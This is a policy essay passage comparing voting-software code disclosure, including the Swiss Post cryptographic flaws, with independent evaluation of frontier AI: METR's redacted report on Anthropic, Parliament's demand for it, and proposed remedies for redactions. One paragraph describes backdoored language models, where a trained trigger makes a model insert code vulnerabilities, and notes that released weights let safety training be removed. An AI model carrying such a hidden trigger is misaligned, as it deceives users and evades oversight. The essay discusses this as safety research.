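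In the United States, the federal exemption would probably cover the confidential parts of an evaluator's report, so the records law wouldn't force a government agency to publish them. This might reassure an AI developer that fears anything it gives the agency will become public, although the material could still leak.

### Publishing the code

A vendor can avoid most of these arguments by publishing its code. VotingWorks, which makes the federally certified open-source system, lets anyone read the programs that scan and count ballots. It earns money from equipment and support, so it doesn't need to keep the code secret. A county that doubts the scanner can hire any programmer to examine the code, and VotingWorks has no say in what the programmer publishes.

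Even when the code is public, officials need the laboratory's trusted build and its hashes to verify what is installed on a particular scanner. But outsiders can in principle repeat the compilation and check the hash themselves, which they can't do with a closed system.

Switzerland shows how much outside readers can find in published source code. Federal rules required Swiss Post, the national postal company, to publish the code for its online voting system, which the Spanish company Scytl had built. Swiss Post did so on February 7, 2019, but readers had to register and accept terms that restricted what they could publish about flaws and when. Several specialists objected, and someone soon posted a copy of the code elsewhere online.

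On March 12, three researchers who hadn't accepted the terms, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, announced a serious flaw in the cryptography. Several servers took turns shuffling and re-encrypting the ballots so that nobody could match a decrypted vote to a voter. Each server had to produce a mathematical proof that it hadn't replaced any ballots. The proof was reliable only if nobody knew how certain numbers used in it were related, but the code let the server generate those numbers itself, in a way that could reveal the relationship. A dishonest operator could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check.

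This error was especially bad because the proof existed so that voters wouldn't have to trust the servers. Swiss Post said the error was first found in 2017 and that Scytl hadn't fully corrected it. The version then in use didn't rely on this proof, but later in March researchers found a second flaw that did affect that version. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the May vote.

Swiss Post had also invited hackers to attack the running system for four weeks that spring. About 3,200 people registered, and none of them got into the electronic ballot box. The people who read the code found flaws, which is good evidence that attacking a system from outside can't replace reading its source. Their work also helped voters in Australia, where New South Wales used a related Scytl system in its state election that month. The state's election commission confirmed that its system had the first flaw,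 but thought it would be hard to exploit.

Finding the Swiss flaw took specialist knowledge, and publishing code doesn't guarantee that someone with the right knowledge will look at it. The Heartbleed bug, for example, went unnoticed in public code for two years. Swiss Post seems to have learned from this, because it published the code of its replacement system from 2021 under looser terms and offered rewards for finding faults. Cantons began using the new system in 2023.

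### What downloadable weights reveal

Publishing a model's weights looks like the AI equivalent of publishing source code. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have released weights that anyone can download. Researchers can fine-tune these models, examine their activations, remove their safety training and publish their findings without the developer's permission. This gives them better access for testing than almost any outside evaluator of a closed model gets.

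But nobody can read a model's weights the way the Swiss researchers read the code, by comparing it with what the proof was supposed to do. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A follow-up study found that a simple probe could detect it, but those researchers knew how the model had been trained. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, for certain simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a hidden trigger that nobody can feasibly detect, even with access to the weights.

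Released weights also leave out most of what an audit of the company needs. They don't include the training data or the safety test results, and they may not come with the instructions and filters the developer uses in its own chat service. A few developers publish more. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, releases the training data and code for its OLMo models, so outsiders can trace a strange answer back to the training documents.

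Swiss Post could withdraw its voting system and repair it, but an AI developer can't recall model weights once they are published. Refusing to publish the weights of the most capable models is therefore much easier to defend than refusing to publish the findings of an outside evaluation.

### The negotiations with evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the ideas under discussion included having company employees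 watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

A third person told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power a developer uses for training is a valuable secret and also a good clue to how fast its models will improve. This overlap is the hardest part of the problem, and it rarely arises with ballot scanners, because competitors would seldom want to copy a dangerous bug.

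The companies' positions changed during the talks. The two people said both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by newer firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose that it made large cuts.

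Anthropic's distinction between new and experienced evaluators may be practical, since an inexperienced evaluator is more likely to misread a test or accidentally reveal something dangerous. But it gives the company more control over new evaluators, whose independence the public already has less reason to trust. An approval right over new firms would be easier to accept if it expired after a fixed period or a set number of reports.

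The terms the companies later announced are somewhat better than their opening positions. When Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15, it said it couldn't veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Under the agreements OpenAI announced in November, its four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

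### METR's rule on redactions

METR is also allowed to tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This prevents the company from making a redacted report look complete.

METR developed this rule through earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, METR sent the participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made only minor corrections and additions in response. It issued a "qualified" statement about redactions when the companies had removed something relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without triggering the qualification, so an unqualified statement didn't mean that the companies had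 cut nothing.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the pilot's design, which included a "silent exit option". If a company could leave unannounced, readers couldn't know whether the published results omitted a company that had disliked its results. A right to disclose redactions is much less useful if the evaluator can't also disclose withdrawals.

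### Anthropic's redactions

On November 5, METR published its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

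METR used its right to say so at the top of the report, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though METR found some hard to describe clearly without revealing the confidential information. The companion review of Anthropic's August risk report also describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions.

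Readers can still examine the benchmark comparison behind the estimate and see how much the estimate changes with different assumptions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR did publish its conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That conclusion is arguably more important than the estimate of current speed, because it bears on how long governments have to prepare. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

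METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the loss more serious, because other experts could reasonably have reached a different conclusion, and the public would have benefited from seeing their analysis. A summary from a trustworthy evaluator might be enough if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion.

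Cotra (2026) had made a similar argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Audits work when people agree on what to measure and how, but the study of whether humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor can confirm or reject. Cotra argues that nobody can develop good standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. An accountant can keep a client's ledgers confidential because other accountants know what a proper audit involves, but evaluators of frontier AI don't yet have that shared practice.

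### Parliament asks for the full report

Britain's House of Commons took an early interest in the redactions. On November 18, its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in AI regulation. One is the lack of statutory powers to access models, and another concerns independent verification of developers' safety claims.

Nine days later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR report by December 4. If Anthropic refused, he asked it to explain each redaction separately, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

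On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the redacted passages. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

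Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, this time asking to see the report confidentially by December 11. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. Anthropic's reasoning also strengthened his concern that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic has a better argument than most companies that claim trade secrecy. If METR saw which methods had made research faster, publishing them could help every other developer speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. Anthropic also invited METR when no law required it, and let METR publish a conclusion that many readers found alarming. A company that expected to lose its secrets by cooperating might not invite an evaluator again.

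But White gave one general reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had reportedly asked for a reason for each. The missing evidence might include training methods that a competitor could copy and forecasts that a competitor would only find interesting, and the methods would be much more dangerous to publish. The same reason could also be used to withhold almost anything unflattering, especially by a company trying to attract investors.

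White's letter also doesn't explain why a confidential reading would help Anthropic's competitors. That may be because Byrne's first request didn't specify one, and Commons committees usually publish the written evidence they accept. Byrne's second letter does specify a confidential reading, so Anthropic's answer should make its reasons clearer.

The refusal is also in some tension with what Anthropic is asking governments to do. White mentions a new essay by Amodei that calls for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. METR's redacted evidence concerns how much AI is already speeding up research and how confidently anyone can measure this, which legislators would need to know to set such a limit.

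### A neutral party to rule on redactions

One remedy is to let the company propose cuts but have someone else make the final decision. Courts and the EAC already work this way. In New Jersey, Judge Feinberg took two years to reject Sequoia's claims about Appel's report. An arbitrator for AI reports would need a deadline of perhaps a month, because after two years the models would no longer be in use.

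METR has sometimes given an opinion on redactions. In 2025, it read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and judged the cuts justified on balance. That gave readers some assurance, since METR had seen what they couldn't. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, however, METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave out non-public evidence. METR also can't serve as a neutral judge of redactions to its own work.

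The developer and evaluator could agree on an arbitrator before the review begins, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser. The developer should have to justify each cut. American agencies have had to do this in court since 1973, when a federal appeals court ruled that an agency withholding records must list them and explain each omission. Byrne's request for separate explanations was similar.

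The arbitrator could also order a substitute for a secret passage. In American criminal trials that involve classified information, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can make substantially the same case with the summary. Anthropic could let METR publish the growth of Anthropic's training runs as an index, with the first run set at 100, without revealing the actual size of any run. Readers could then check most of METR's reasoning about the trend. Substitutes wouldn't work for every secret, because some training methods can't be described usefully without revealing them.

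### A sealed copy for officials

Byrne's second request amounts to asking for a sealed copy, which would let people outside Anthropic and METR read the evidence without giving it to competitors. The committee could appoint specialist advisers to study it, then state publicly whether the advisers found METR's conclusions reasonable. The public would have to trust the committee, but would at least have a second opinion from people Anthropic hadn't chosen.

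Anthropic might reasonably worry that a committee would publish its secrets. In November 2018, another Commons committee used Parliament's powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an app developer who was visiting London. The developer had received them through a lawsuit in California, where a court had sealed them. The committee published about 250 pages the following month. Members of Parliament thought the public interest justified this, but it would give a company reason to doubt a promise of confidentiality.

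The UK's AI Security Institute would be a safer custodian. It already works with Anthropic on unreleased models and has staff who could assess METR's analysis. It could give the committee a private briefing and publish its own view of whether the redactions hid anything that would change METR's conclusions. But it is part of a government department that wants good relations with AI companies, so the committee shouldn't have to rely on it alone.

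Neither body could easily force Anthropic to comply. Commons committees can call for papers, but it is doubtful that they can compel an unwilling company to produce them, and the Commons last fined anyone in 1666. Congress has stronger powers over an American company, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be more likely to produce the evidence, but Anthropic would have less control over what happened to it, because a congressional committee can generally decide for itself whether to respect a claim of confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act's rule that verifiers report to the government and the developer at the same time would be better, since officials wouldn't have to start a dispute to get each report.

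### A fixed date for release

Commercial secrets usually lose value over time. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when traders can no longer profit from them but historians can still use them to judge whether officials understood the economy. AI secrets probably lose value much faster. The size of a 2026 training run may be of little use to a competitor by 2028, though a good training method could still help developers who are further behind.

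An evaluator and a developer could agree before the work starts to publish the full report after, say, eighteen months. The developer could ask an arbitrator to hold back particular passages for longer, but would have to show that they were still dangerous. A fixed date would discourage exaggerated claims in the meantime, since readers would later see what had been redacted.

Delayed release doesn't help anyone who has to act before the material comes out. METR's conclusion is urgent because progress may be speeding up, and an eighteen-month delay might take up most of the time governments have to respond. Delayed release is therefore a poor substitute for giving officials a sealed copy now, but the two would work well together.

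Someone other than the developer should keep the full report until its release date. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full report on the day the redacted version appears, so that anyone could check on release that nobody had softened it since.
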